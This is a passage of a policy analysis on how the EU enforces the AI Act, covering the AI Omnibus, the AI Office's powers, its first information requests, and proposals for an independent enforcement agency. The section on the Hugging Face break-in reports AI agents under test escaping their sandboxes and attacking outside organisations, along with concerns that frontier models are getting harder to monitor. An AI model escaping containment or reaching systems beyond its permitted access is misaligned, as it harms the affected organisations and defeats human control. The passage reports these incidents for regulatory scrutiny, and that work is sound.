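But the legislators also pushed for lighter rules, sometimes going further than the Commission. They took most machinery out of the Act's direct scope, which the Commission had not proposed. They also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where companies can skip some duties for high-risk AI because other product laws protect people equally well. Parliament or the governments can veto its choices.

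### Effects on general-purpose models

The Omnibus left unchanged Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which set out the main duties of providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, as planned (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)).

Some smaller changes affect model developers. When a company builds a high-risk system on another developer's model, the company and the developer must agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will provide. The Omnibus explicitly names model suppliers in this rule and makes a breach punishable by a fine, but the rule won't apply until the high-risk rules do. Developers of existing chatbots and image generators also got four more months to mark AI-generated content.

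The Commission did not use the Omnibus to propose weaker safety duties for frontier developers or a later start for fines. The Omnibus was its best opportunity to protect these companies from the Act, so this is fairly good evidence against the claim that it is lenient with them. However, it may have preferred to adjust the Code and guidelines later without a vote in Parliament.

The delays mainly help companies that put AI into products and services, including many of the European companies that had asked for a pause. This could mean the Commission wanted more European firms to use AI, but it could also have delayed the rules because it was worried that standards were missing.

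### More powers for the AI Office

The AI Office gained a good deal of power. It could already supervise AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model. It now has sole responsibility for them, with exceptions such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. It is also solely responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT and the AI features of Google Search probably fall within its remit.

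For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises, order companies to keep data and impose daily penalties. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaches of the model rules. The Office can also close a case by accepting a company's promises and making them binding, which allows more bargaining.

The final law gives these powers to "the AI Office" by name, whereas the Act gives the Commission the power to fine model providers. The difference may not matter much, since the Office is part of the Commission and its decisions probably count as the Commission's.

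The Omnibus partly addresses the complaint by Novelli and colleagues that the Act did not guarantee the AI Office's resources. The Act now entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but the EU's normal budget procedure still applies, so the clause guarantees no particular amount. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 people for the new work and could move 15 of them from other jobs. The remaining 38 match the number of additional staff that India Today reported in 2026. If these are the same posts, they came with extra duties and did little to relieve the shortage in the safety unit.

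A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can now also ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. The procedure helps answer the complaint that nobody can challenge the Commission's failure to open a case, but it does not cover the duties on models, and the Office need not publish its reasons.

If the Commission wanted weak enforcement, it probably would not have asked to take on so much more of it. But the transfer does strengthen the complaint about concentrated power. Article 70 requires national authorities to be independent, and the Omnibus moved some of their work to an office inside a politician's department without requiring that office to be independent too.

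### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission gave up entirely on another proposed AI law, the AI Liability Directive, which it had put forward in 2022 to help people sue for harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced its plan to withdraw the proposal in February 2025, on the same day that von der Leyen launched the InvestAI initiative in Paris.

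The Commission said it saw no prospect of an agreement, although the timing suggests there may have been other reasons. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave Parliament a fuller explanation in October 2026. He said the Commission had supported the directive but national governments had been very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

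This is plausible, since the governments had made little progress in more than two years. But the Commission could have kept the proposal or offered a narrower one, so its own priorities probably played some part.

In 2026, several MEPs called for the directive to be revived. Benifei argued that fines can punish companies without compensating victims, who may still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system makes its own decisions. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted AI companies held to the same standards as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who had helped guide the Omnibus through Parliament, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" by demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind. Only the Commission can make a new proposal, though Parliament can request one.

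The directive matters to the dispute about enforcement because it would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue. They can sue even if the AI Office never opens a case, and judges, unlike the Commission, have no AI investment programme to protect. The directive would therefore have given the EU some protection against a regulator that was reluctant to act, whether that was the Commission or an independent agency.

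### Changing the law and enforcing it

An independent enforcer could not have stopped the Omnibus or saved the liability directive, because the Commission would still have had the right to propose and withdraw laws. Parliament and national governments approved the delays, and an agency has to apply the law as it stands. Even if an agency had been ready in August 2026 to investigate a recruitment company under the high-risk rules, it could not yet have enforced them. The Omnibus is therefore good evidence that promoting AI influences EU legislation, but weak evidence for moving enforcement out of the Commission.

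An agency could at least have objected in public. The EU's data protection supervisor and the board of national data protection authorities, both independent of the Commission, did so in a joint opinion on the Omnibus in January 2026. They opposed dropping the registration of systems that providers consider low-risk. The final law kept this requirement, but the two bodies had no vote, and the legislators may have had other reasons for keeping it.

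Codes and guidelines are different, because the Commission, as enforcer, helps decide what they contain. In July 2025 it published guidelines on who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model. A company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, the company could use about 3 × 10^24 operations without taking on a provider's duties. Very few companies that adapt models use close to that much.

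The guidelines thus spared most European firms that build on American or Chinese models. That suits the Commission's wish to spread the use of AI. But the Act sets no threshold, and a regulator with no promotional role might also have chosen a high one to avoid supervising thousands of small companies. The Commission also promised to treat companies that signed the Code as acting in good faith during the first year, even if they had not yet met all its commitments. This conceded little, because the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

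The Omnibus has since given the Commission more control over codes. Previously, the Commission and the AI Board jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission now decides, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion and publish its assessment. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make a code valid throughout the EU, which would have required a vote by national representatives. The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect. However, a provider can still rely on an adequate code to show that it complies with the Act.

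If the Commission accepted a new Code in 2028 that dropped outside evaluation, neither Parliament nor the national governments would have a vote. A developer that followed the Code could cite the Commission's approval if anyone later questioned its testing. An independent enforcer could prevent this only if the law also gave it the job of assessing codes and writing guidelines. If it took over only investigations and fines, it would still be working from the Commission's view of what the Act requires.

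## How the Commission has enforced so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies, but it had not opened a formal proceeding over a general-purpose model, announced an evaluation of one or fined a provider. It was reportedly about to open its first cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to judge the Commission on, so its longer record of enforcing other digital laws against American platforms is also useful evidence of how it responds to political pressure.

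### The first requests for information

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. Later dates in other reports mostly refer to when Virkkunen confirmed the requests. She did so in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, but a legal analysis on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), gives 29 August.

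*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most seem to have been about copyright. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published this summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

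Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

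Virkkunen said that some providers did not get the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. This may be efficient, since a company that answers informally does not need a formal letter. But the Commission has not published the list of recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether it left a company out because the company had been open or to stay on good terms with it.

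The letters, titled "Simple request for information", were a mild first step. Companies have to answer, but according to Euractiv, the Commission can fine a company for not replying only after it has sent a second request. Even so, the letters were a change of tone from the Commission's approach before August, which Mätzler describes as very cooperative.

The Commission has also given outsiders ways to send it evidence. Companies that build products on another developer's model can report suspected breaches through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the public and whistleblowers have separate tools. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful, because a developer's own staff could know about an incident that the AI Office would never find. However, the Commission does not have to open a case when it receives a complaint.

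### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

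The analysis on 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI staff noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let the training continue. If that is right, the company failed to act on a known risk, the kind of failure the AI Act's safety duties should prevent.

The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the post.

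Benifei's criticism was a little unfair to the AI Office, because in July it could not yet fine companies or compel them to answer. Axel Voss's complaint in the autumn about weak enforcement was fairer, because by then the Commission had held its enforcement powers for almost two months and had taken no public step beyond asking questions. Uuk notes that Voss also accused the Commission of neglecting AI liability since the start of its term.

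The Commission first responded in general terms. On 31 July, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). When the Commission announced that enforcement was starting, it named AI acting outside human control as one of the risks that the rules address (announcement reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

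In October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss the loss-of-control incidents. Virkkunen then confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She suggested that AI companies' warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but added that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

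OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

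On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

This is modest evidence against the claim that the Commission avoids confronting AI companies, since it could have used the voluntary documents as an excuse to do nothing. But so far the AI Office has relied on what the companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers'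 claims, because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

### Whether the AI Act covers testing before release

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work, and its definition of a provider refers to placing a model on the market. According to the analysis on 虎嗅网, these definitions leave it unclear whether the duties to test models, secure them and report incidents apply before release. If they do not, an unreleased model could break into other companies' computers without its developer breaching the Act.

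There is, however, a good argument that the duty begins before release. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the models' "development", sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, although they do not bind courts. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

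The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly, even though the agents did reach real computers.

It would be safer for the Commission to start from the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in the EU. Those models make both companies providers, and both must manage the risks properly. If the July incident showed that OpenAI's procedures were weak, the Commission could ask whether the company had used the same procedures for a model already in use in Europe.

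Timing is another difficulty. Model providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, weeks after the break-in. OpenAI's lawyers would probably argue that the Commission cannot fine the company for faults in July. The Commission could avoid this dispute if it found that the faults continued after 2 August.

Uncertainty about how far the Act reaches is a reason for slow action that is unrelated to the Commission's dual mandate, because an independent agency would have to apply the same text. The uncertainty would matter less to an agency willing to lose a case. The Commission could open a proceeding and let the EU courts settle the question, but if it lost, developers would know that the Act did not cover their internal tests.

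### The Commission's record against American platforms

The AI Office has not been slow compared with enforcement of other EU digital laws. The table shows how long the Commission took to act when it first enforced the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

| Law | Main duties enforceable from | First formal proceeding | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, largest platforms | August 2023 | December 2023, against X | December 2025: X, €120 million |
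| DMA | March 2024 | March 2024, against Alphabet, Apple and Meta | April 2025: Apple, €500 million; Meta, €200 million |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | None by early December 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

The DSA is a better guide than the DMA to how quickly the Commission might enforce the AI Act. The Commission opened its first DMA cases within three weeks, but some of the suspected breaches were visible to any phone user, unlike a developer's safety procedures. Under the DSA, it took almost four months to open a case and two more years to impose a fine. At that pace, the first AI Act fine would come in late 2028 or early 2029.

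The DMA cases also show political influence more clearly than anything under the AI Act. The Commission opened the Apple, Meta and Google cases on the same day in March 2024 and was supposed to try to finish within a year. It decided the Apple and Meta cases about a month late, after American tariff threats. The Google search fine, which was reportedly ready when von der Leyen held it back, was still pending in May 2026. Küsters's *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* cites reports that the College of Commissioners had intervened because of American diplomatic pressure.

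The same team applied the same law in all three cases, so a new law or a general staff shortage cannot fully explain why the Google case took so much longer. It may have been harder because it concerned how Google ranks its own services in search results. But a fine that is ready needs no further investigation, so the delay in issuing it is the best evidence that politics held up a decision.

Political pressure had also delayed an earlier fine against Google under ordinary competition law. Bertuzzi's *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* cites 2025 media reports that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had lobbied to postpone the fine because he feared it would damage the EU's trade truce with the United States. The delay lasted only days, and the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025.

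Later in 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million despite the threat of new American tariffs. This was probably the search fine, and if so, the pressure delayed the decision by months but did not prevent it. The Commission had also fined Apple, Meta and X while Donald Trump was president, and in 2026 it brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules. It can therefore enforce the law against American companies, contrary to what some critics say, but those who say it lets trade policy affect the timing have a good case.

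Trade policy may also have affected the size of the fines. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, but those on Apple and Meta came to roughly 0.15%, and €890 million is about 0.25% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Small fines would suit a Commission that wants to enforce the law without provoking the US government, but they would also be reasonable for short breaches of a new law.

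### Counting decisions before and after Trump's inauguration

Küsters tried to measure the effect of American pressure by counting official documents, using a database on the DMA kept by researchers in Düsseldorf and Newcastle. He compared the period from March 2024 to Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 with the period from then until mid-May 2026.

| Documents per month | Before the inauguration (10.5 months) | After the inauguration (16.5 months) | Change |
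|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 3.44 | 4.05 | +18% |
| Formal enforcement decisions | 1.34 | 0.85 | −37% |
| Press releases | 1.15 | 1.63 | +42% |

Küsters concludes that enforcement has become "more communicative and less binding", but he says the figures do not prove political interference. The database covers only a selection of documents, the period is short, and the DMA may simply have matured.

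The monthly rates correspond to about 14 decisions in each period, so the rate fell only because the second period was longer. If decisions came at random at a constant average rate, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in four.

The number of decisions can also fall while enforcement becomes tougher, because the count treats every decision as equal. Some decisions in the first period determined which companies and services the law covered, and that work naturally declines over time. The second period included the first two fines and ended before the €890 million fine.

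Küsters also found that the database had 12 records of stakeholder workshops from before the inauguration and four from after it. He argues that the law becoming more mature cannot explain this decline, because outsiders use the workshops to inform enforcement as it happens. His argument is not entirely convincing, since companies have more to explain when they first change their products to comply with a law. His count is therefore weaker evidence of trade pressure than the history of the Google fine.

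Küsters is more persuasive about the Commission's motive. He points out that it has to police the same American companies whose cooperation it needs to attract investment for its AI Continent Action Plan. His argument comes closer than most critics' to the claim that promoting AI affects how the Commission enforces its rules, although all his evidence is about platforms and trade.

### Why inaction is hard to interpret

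Bruegel points out that inaction is hard to prove wrong. If the Commission does nothing, it can say it is still collecting evidence, and this may be true. Only officials and the company would know whether the Commission already had enough.

Küsters explains that the courts let the Commission choose which cases to pursue as long as it applies objective criteria and gives reasons. A decision driven mainly by trade policy could be a misuse of its powers, but the standard of proof is high. In competition law, the courts have also held that nobody can force the Commission to open a case.

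Slow enforcement of the AI Act could have at least five causes, and more than one may apply. They would produce different patterns, which should be easier to see once the Commission has handled more cases.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion of AI | Gentler treatment of companies that the Commission wants to help or needs as investors | No finished case to compare |
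| Trade pressure | Longer delays for American companies than for Chinese or European ones; finished decisions held back by the College | Seen with Google under other laws, not yet under the AI Act |
| Too few staff | Delays for companies of every nationality, mainly during testing and investigation | No evaluation announced |
| Gaps in the law | Slow action on internal testing, faster action where duties are clear | Lawyers dispute the Act's reach over testing |
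| New powers | A slow start that speeds up after the first cases | A pace similar to the DSA's |

The requests about training data may be the clearest test of the Commission's willingness to enforce. Officials do not need to test a model to check whether its provider has published a summary. The duty plainly applies to models on the market, so the research exemption is no excuse. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, but they must already have done so for newer ones. If the Commission has not acted against any persistent offender by the end of 2027, a shortage of engineers or a gap in the law will be a poor explanation.

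That test would not distinguish the effect of promotion from that of trade pressure. To tell them apart, the Commission would have to find similar breaches by Mistral and an American developer, because promotion would lead it to favour Mistral and trade pressure would lead it to favour the American company.

Google's September incident resembled Anthropic's, but the proceedings Bloomberg described concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be only because Google disclosed its incident later. But Google could also become an important customer of the gigafactories, so if the Commission never opened a case against it on similar facts, the Commission would need to explain why.

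The stage at which a case stops can also help show whether the cause is a lack of staff or political pressure. A lack of staff should mostly cause delays before officials finish their draft. About 100 of the AI Office's 140 staff do not work on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Political pressure can stop a case at any stage, but it is most visible when a finished draft waits for the College. Outsiders learned about the Google delays only through leaks, so a public record of when officials submit a draft decision would make such delays much easier to detect.

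A formal proceeding against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would be only weak evidence that the Commission is willing to fine them. The Commission opened its case against Google promptly too, and the political trouble came when it was time to impose the fine. The reason for the timing would also be unclear. The Commission might be acting because its officials have finally read the answers, or because it expects less retaliation from Trump after his party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hoped this loss would make a global agreement on AI more likely.

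## Proposals for an independent enforcer

Researchers, politicians and think tanks have been proposing an EU agency for AI since at least 2020. The early plans gave the agency little power over companies, but most current ones would let it investigate and fine AI developers without asking the College of Commissioners. Any such agency needs a new EU law. Only the Commission can propose one, so it would have to propose giving up its own power. The Commission could also separate enforcement from promotion internally without a new law.

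### Early plans for an AI agency

*A European Agency for AI* is a brief from SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI, published in November 2020, five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposed agency would write guidance, run an alert system for AI risks, set benchmarks for enforcement and help coordinate national authorities. The brief lists no power to investigate or fine companies. It proposes guaranteed funding but gives no budget or staff numbers, and it outlines a management board and an executive director but does not specify who would appoint them.

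SHERPA's agency would also have had a mild dual mandate, because its tasks included promoting regulatory sandboxes and the EU's approach to AI abroad. Its best feature was a review every five years, in which the European Parliament, with help from an independent expert, would have assessed the agency and could have proposed abolishing it.

Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, wanted something closer to a full agency. PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook* describes their proposed AI Office as having its own legal personality, funding and staff, and as independent but accountable to Parliament and the member states. Parliament adopted a version of this plan in June 2023. National authorities would have held the votes on the Office's management board, with a non-voting seat for the Commission. But the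 Office would mainly have coordinated national enforcers, who would have kept the power to fine.

Some supporters of an independent enforcer wanted it to help companies too. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency* backed a central body partly to align companies' aims with the EU's strategic goals. An agency with that task would have had much the same conflict between promoting and regulating AI as the Commission, however independent its leaders were.

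The final AI Act kept the name "AI Office" but put the Office inside the Commission. The negotiators met in private, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Cost was probably one, and Bruegel notes that national governments have been more reluctant than Parliament to create independent enforcement agencies. Speed was probably another. After ChatGPT's release, the legislators added rules for general-purpose models, and these were to apply from August 2025. A new agency could not have been ready by then, but the Commission could set up an office by its own decision, and did so in January 2024.

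### The review clause

Parliament secured a promise to reconsider whether an agency is needed, after failing to get a similar assessment in the Digital Services Act negotiations. Article 112 of the AI Act requires a review of the AI Office in 2028 and a review of the need for an agency in 2029. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must repeat the second review every four years. By August 2031 it must also assess the Act's enforcement, and it may then propose an agency again.

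The AI Omnibus seems to have left the 2028 and 2029 dates unchanged. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 112* page still listed them a month after the Omnibus took effect, and Zenner and Koomen used them in September 2026.

The 2028 evaluation will probably come too early to be of much use. If the Commission enforces the AI Act at the pace of the Digital Services Act, it will not have fined a model provider by then. The Commission must publish the 2029 report, but it must propose a law only "where appropriate". It must also take account of the views of Parliament and the member states, a weaker check than SHERPA's idea of letting Parliament run the review.

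An agency that depended on this process would also start work late. The Commission proposed the EU's newest enforcement agency, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, in July 2021. The law passed in 2024, and the authority will start supervising companies directly in 2028. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in August 2029 would start supervising companies directly in early 2036.

### ESMA and AMLA as models

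Most current proposals borrow from the EU's financial regulators. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised credit rating agencies since 2011 and supervises trade repositories, which are databases of financial trades. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will supervise 40 large financial groups. Both can investigate companies and fine them without the Commission's approval, subject to review by the EU courts.

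The law allows the leaders of both agencies to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job, for example because of permanent incapacity. The agencies also charge fees to the companies they supervise, so a government that dislikes a decision cannot easily cut off their funding. Neither agency is wholly separate from politics. The Commission, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, all take part in choosing AMLA's chair.

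At ESMA, the heads of the national authorities vote on fines. At AMLA, an executive board with a chair and five other full-time members decides, while national authorities sit on a separate general board. AMLA's arrangement would suit AI better. If national regulators voted on a fine for Mistral, the French regulator would be in an awkward position, and others might expect a favour in return for supporting France.

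ESMA's record offers a little evidence that an EU agency can act against American companies. The credit rating industry is largely American, and ESMA fined Moody's €3.7 million in 2021. But a fine of that size was unlikely to provoke a trade war, whereas the maximum fine for Google under the AI Act would be more than €10 billion. AMLA, the model that most designers prefer, has not yet supervised anyone, so its protections have not been tested under pressure.

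### Bruegel's plan for the Digital Services Act

Bruegel proposes an agency modelled on AMLA to enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA). It would supervise, inspect and audit the largest platforms and search engines, and decide on fines and remedies. The Commission would still choose which platforms fall under the strictest rules. It would also make the final decision on the broad principles for judging whether a platform has reduced its risks. The agency would set the technical measures and audit standards.

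Bruegel roughly estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 staff. It bases this on AMLA, which expects to employ slightly more than 400 people for its 40 financial groups, or about ten for each, and applies the same ratio to 21 platforms and search engines. Many of the staff would come from the Commission's DSA unit and its Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, and national regulators would lend others. The existing annual fee on large platforms could pay for much of the work.

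Bruegel expects the agency to take three or four years to set up after the law changes. Turning the existing board of national DSA enforcers into an agency would be faster, but the Commission chairs that board, so its structure would have to change radically. Bruegel does not yet recommend the same step for the AI Act, mainly because the law is still changing. Even so, Bruegel's design is the most detailed precedent for the broader plans.

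Such plans have drawn some political interest. Ministers from 13 EU countries discussed a single digital regulator in October 2025, according to Bruegel. The discussion did not commit any of those countries to funding one.

### An agency for AI alone

Before the AI Act was final, *Guardians of the Digital Frontier* (Pavlidis, 2024) proposed an agency that would directly supervise "high-risk entities" and leave the rest to national authorities. The agency would also support those authorities and encourage them to work in similar ways. The model is the European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks and leaves smaller ones to national supervisors.

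Pavlidis worried more about fragmentation than about the Commission. If 27 countries supervised AI differently, companies could choose the most lenient one, and governments might compete to attract them. The AI Act and the Omnibus have since dealt with part of this problem by giving the Commission sole responsibility for general-purpose models and for many systems built on them. A reader who shares only this worry has less reason to want an agency now than in 2023.

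The 2024 paper argues for an agency and calls for transparency and public accountability, but it doesn't specify who would appoint the agency's leaders, how many staff it would need or who would fund it.

Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, revisits the question now that the AI Office exists. He argues that a stronger agency could improve risk assessment, make policy more coherent and help international cooperation. It would also serve the EU's aim of technological sovereignty, or less dependence on foreign technology. This last aim could recreate the bias that independence from the Commission is supposed to remove, because an agency that had to reduce Europe's dependence on American AI would have a reason to treat Mistral more gently than OpenAI.

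### CERRE's European Digital Enforcement Agency

CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) offers a more radical option. An EU agency would take over the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Each country would have one digital regulator, which would handle complaints, check that companies followed the agency's decisions and perhaps supervise smaller firms.

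The agency would copy the structure of the ECB. National governments would appoint a small, full-time executive board, and Parliament would confirm its members. The heads of the national regulators would form a second board and act in a personal capacity. CERRE does not specify the terms of office. At the ECB, only the Court of Justice can remove executive board members, and they serve a single, non-renewable term of eight years, which gives them less reason to please governments.

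CERRE proposes creating the agency by merging the board of national DSA enforcers with BEREC, the EU body for telecoms regulators. Neither has experience of testing advanced AI models, so the agency would still need the AI Office's engineers. CERRE asks for "sufficient" staff and money but gives no figures and no start date for the agency.

It also proposes giving politicians a legitimate way to tell the agency their broad priorities without intervening in individual cases. This is sensible because any enforcer with limited staff has to choose which risks matter most. But during tariff talks, a government could present a request to leave American developers alone as a broad priority.

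CERRE's members include regulators, universities and companies that the agency would supervise. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the proposal appeared. CERRE says that these members are not responsible for the contents. Critics with no such members describe the Commission's conflict in a similar way.

Still, the companies' interest is a reason to examine details such as the stakeholders' committee, on which regulated companies would sit alongside their competitors and users. CERRE wants the committee to be balanced, but model providers had better access than other participants during the drafting of the Code of Practice, and they could gain a similar advantage on the committee.

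### Zenner and Koomen's three steps

Zenner and Koomen argue that a powerful new agency would meet too much resistance if the EU tried to create it all at once. They propose starting in 2027 with a forum where the EU's digital regulators share information, write joint guidance and coordinate difficult cases. It would copy a British forum of four regulators. The Commission would chair it without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, would provide the secretariat. The forum could not investigate or fine anyone, and Zenner and Koomen accept that it would not protect enforcement from foreign pressure.

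Their main proposal is the second step, a Digital Enforcement Agency. It would enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the DMA and the DSA, and would take some cross-border data cases when national authorities had failed. It could open investigations on its own initiative, inspect companies, interview people and impose fines and remedies. Its executive board would take the final decisions.

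The Commission would draw up a shortlist for the chair and five other full-time board members. Parliament would have to approve the candidates before the Council appointed them. The chair would serve five years, renewable once, and the Council could dismiss the chair only on grounds like those that apply at ESMA and AMLA. Current politicians and Commission officials from head of unit upwards could not apply, and candidates would need at least six years in a senior national enforcement job.

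These rules would keep out obvious political appointments. They would also exclude the managers who now run AI enforcement and most people who learned about frontier models by working on them. The shortlist and the renewable term would leave the Commission with some influence. A chair in the fourth year of a first term, hoping for a second, might hesitate to fine a company during a trade negotiation. A single longer term like the ECB's would remove that incentive.

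The agency would start with 450 to 500 staff, based on AMLA's ratio of ten staff per supervised company. Zenner and Koomen count a company once for each area in which the agency supervises it, so Google counts several times. About 140 people would work on general-purpose models and data processing, an area with 10 to 14 companies. The whole AI Office has about that many now.

The agency would get its money from protected lines in the EU budget and from fees. At €150,000 per employee, it would cost about €70 million a year. The Commission already collects roughly €58 million a year in DSA fees, according to a report that Zenner and Koomen cite, but the AI Act has no equivalent. If model providers paid for the 140 staff in their area, they would pay €21 million in total, or about €1.5–2 million per company. OpenAI and Google would hardly notice this expense but Mistral might, so the fee should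 probably depend on a company's size.

The plan also deals with slow cases, which few of the others do. The law would set a deadline for each stage of a case, from its opening to the final decision. If the agency missed one, it would have to notify an independent oversight board, and an appeal board could then set a binding date. Outside experts who advised the agency would have to disclose their work for the companies it supervises.

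### The case for converting HaDEA

Zenner and Koomen would build their agency from the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA). An executive agency runs EU spending programmes under the Commission's supervision. HaDEA's programmes cover health, digital technology, industry and space. Under the proposal, it would pass them to other executive agencies.

Zenner and Koomen chose HaDEA because it has offices in Brussels, personnel and accounting departments, and no strong group of supporters to defend its present work. It also has a history of change, as its predecessor began with health in 2005 and took on consumer and farming programmes in 2014, before HaDEA succeeded it in 2021. Zenner and Koomen want to make the next change part of the negotiations on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, when governments will be reorganising programmes anyway.

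The conversion would save less work than it seems to. An executive agency cannot enforce the law against private companies, so the EU would need a new founding law as well as amendments to the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA. The paper's summary says there would be "no standalone legislative proposal", but a later footnote says the founding law is legally necessary.

HaDEA would also contribute few of the enforcers. About 350 would come from the Commission's enforcement teams, counting their planned expansion, and the other 100 to 150 would be new recruits. HaDEA would mainly provide an office building and a payroll system, which are useful, but the lack of them was not the main reason AMLA took so long.

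HaDEA's location is a more practical advantage. It is already in Brussels, so it could take over the AI Office's engineers without asking them to move. Using it could also avoid a contest like the one over AMLA, which nine cities competed to host before Frankfurt won in 2024. But the plan would make HaDEA a different kind of agency, and a government that wanted to host it might try to reopen the question of where it should be based.

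Timing is the weakest part of the proposal. The Commission published its main proposals for the next budget in July 2025, so supporters would have to add the agency during the negotiations. Even if the Commission proposed the founding law in 2027, an agency that developed at AMLA's pace would not be fully working until late 2033 or 2034, near the end of that budget.

Zenner and Koomen's third step is to change the EU treaties. This would allow fully independent enforcers for cybersecurity, telecoms and competition as well as for AI, data and platforms. It would also settle doubts about how much discretion an agency can have under the current treaties. Every member state would have to agree to the change and ratify it, and Zenner and Koomen say whether this is achievable is an open question.

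| Design | Powers | Leaders | Funding | Staff | Commission's role | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-funded research plan, 2020 | Guidance and coordination | Director and boards, appointment open | Guaranteed, source open | Not given | Receives advice | As soon as possible |
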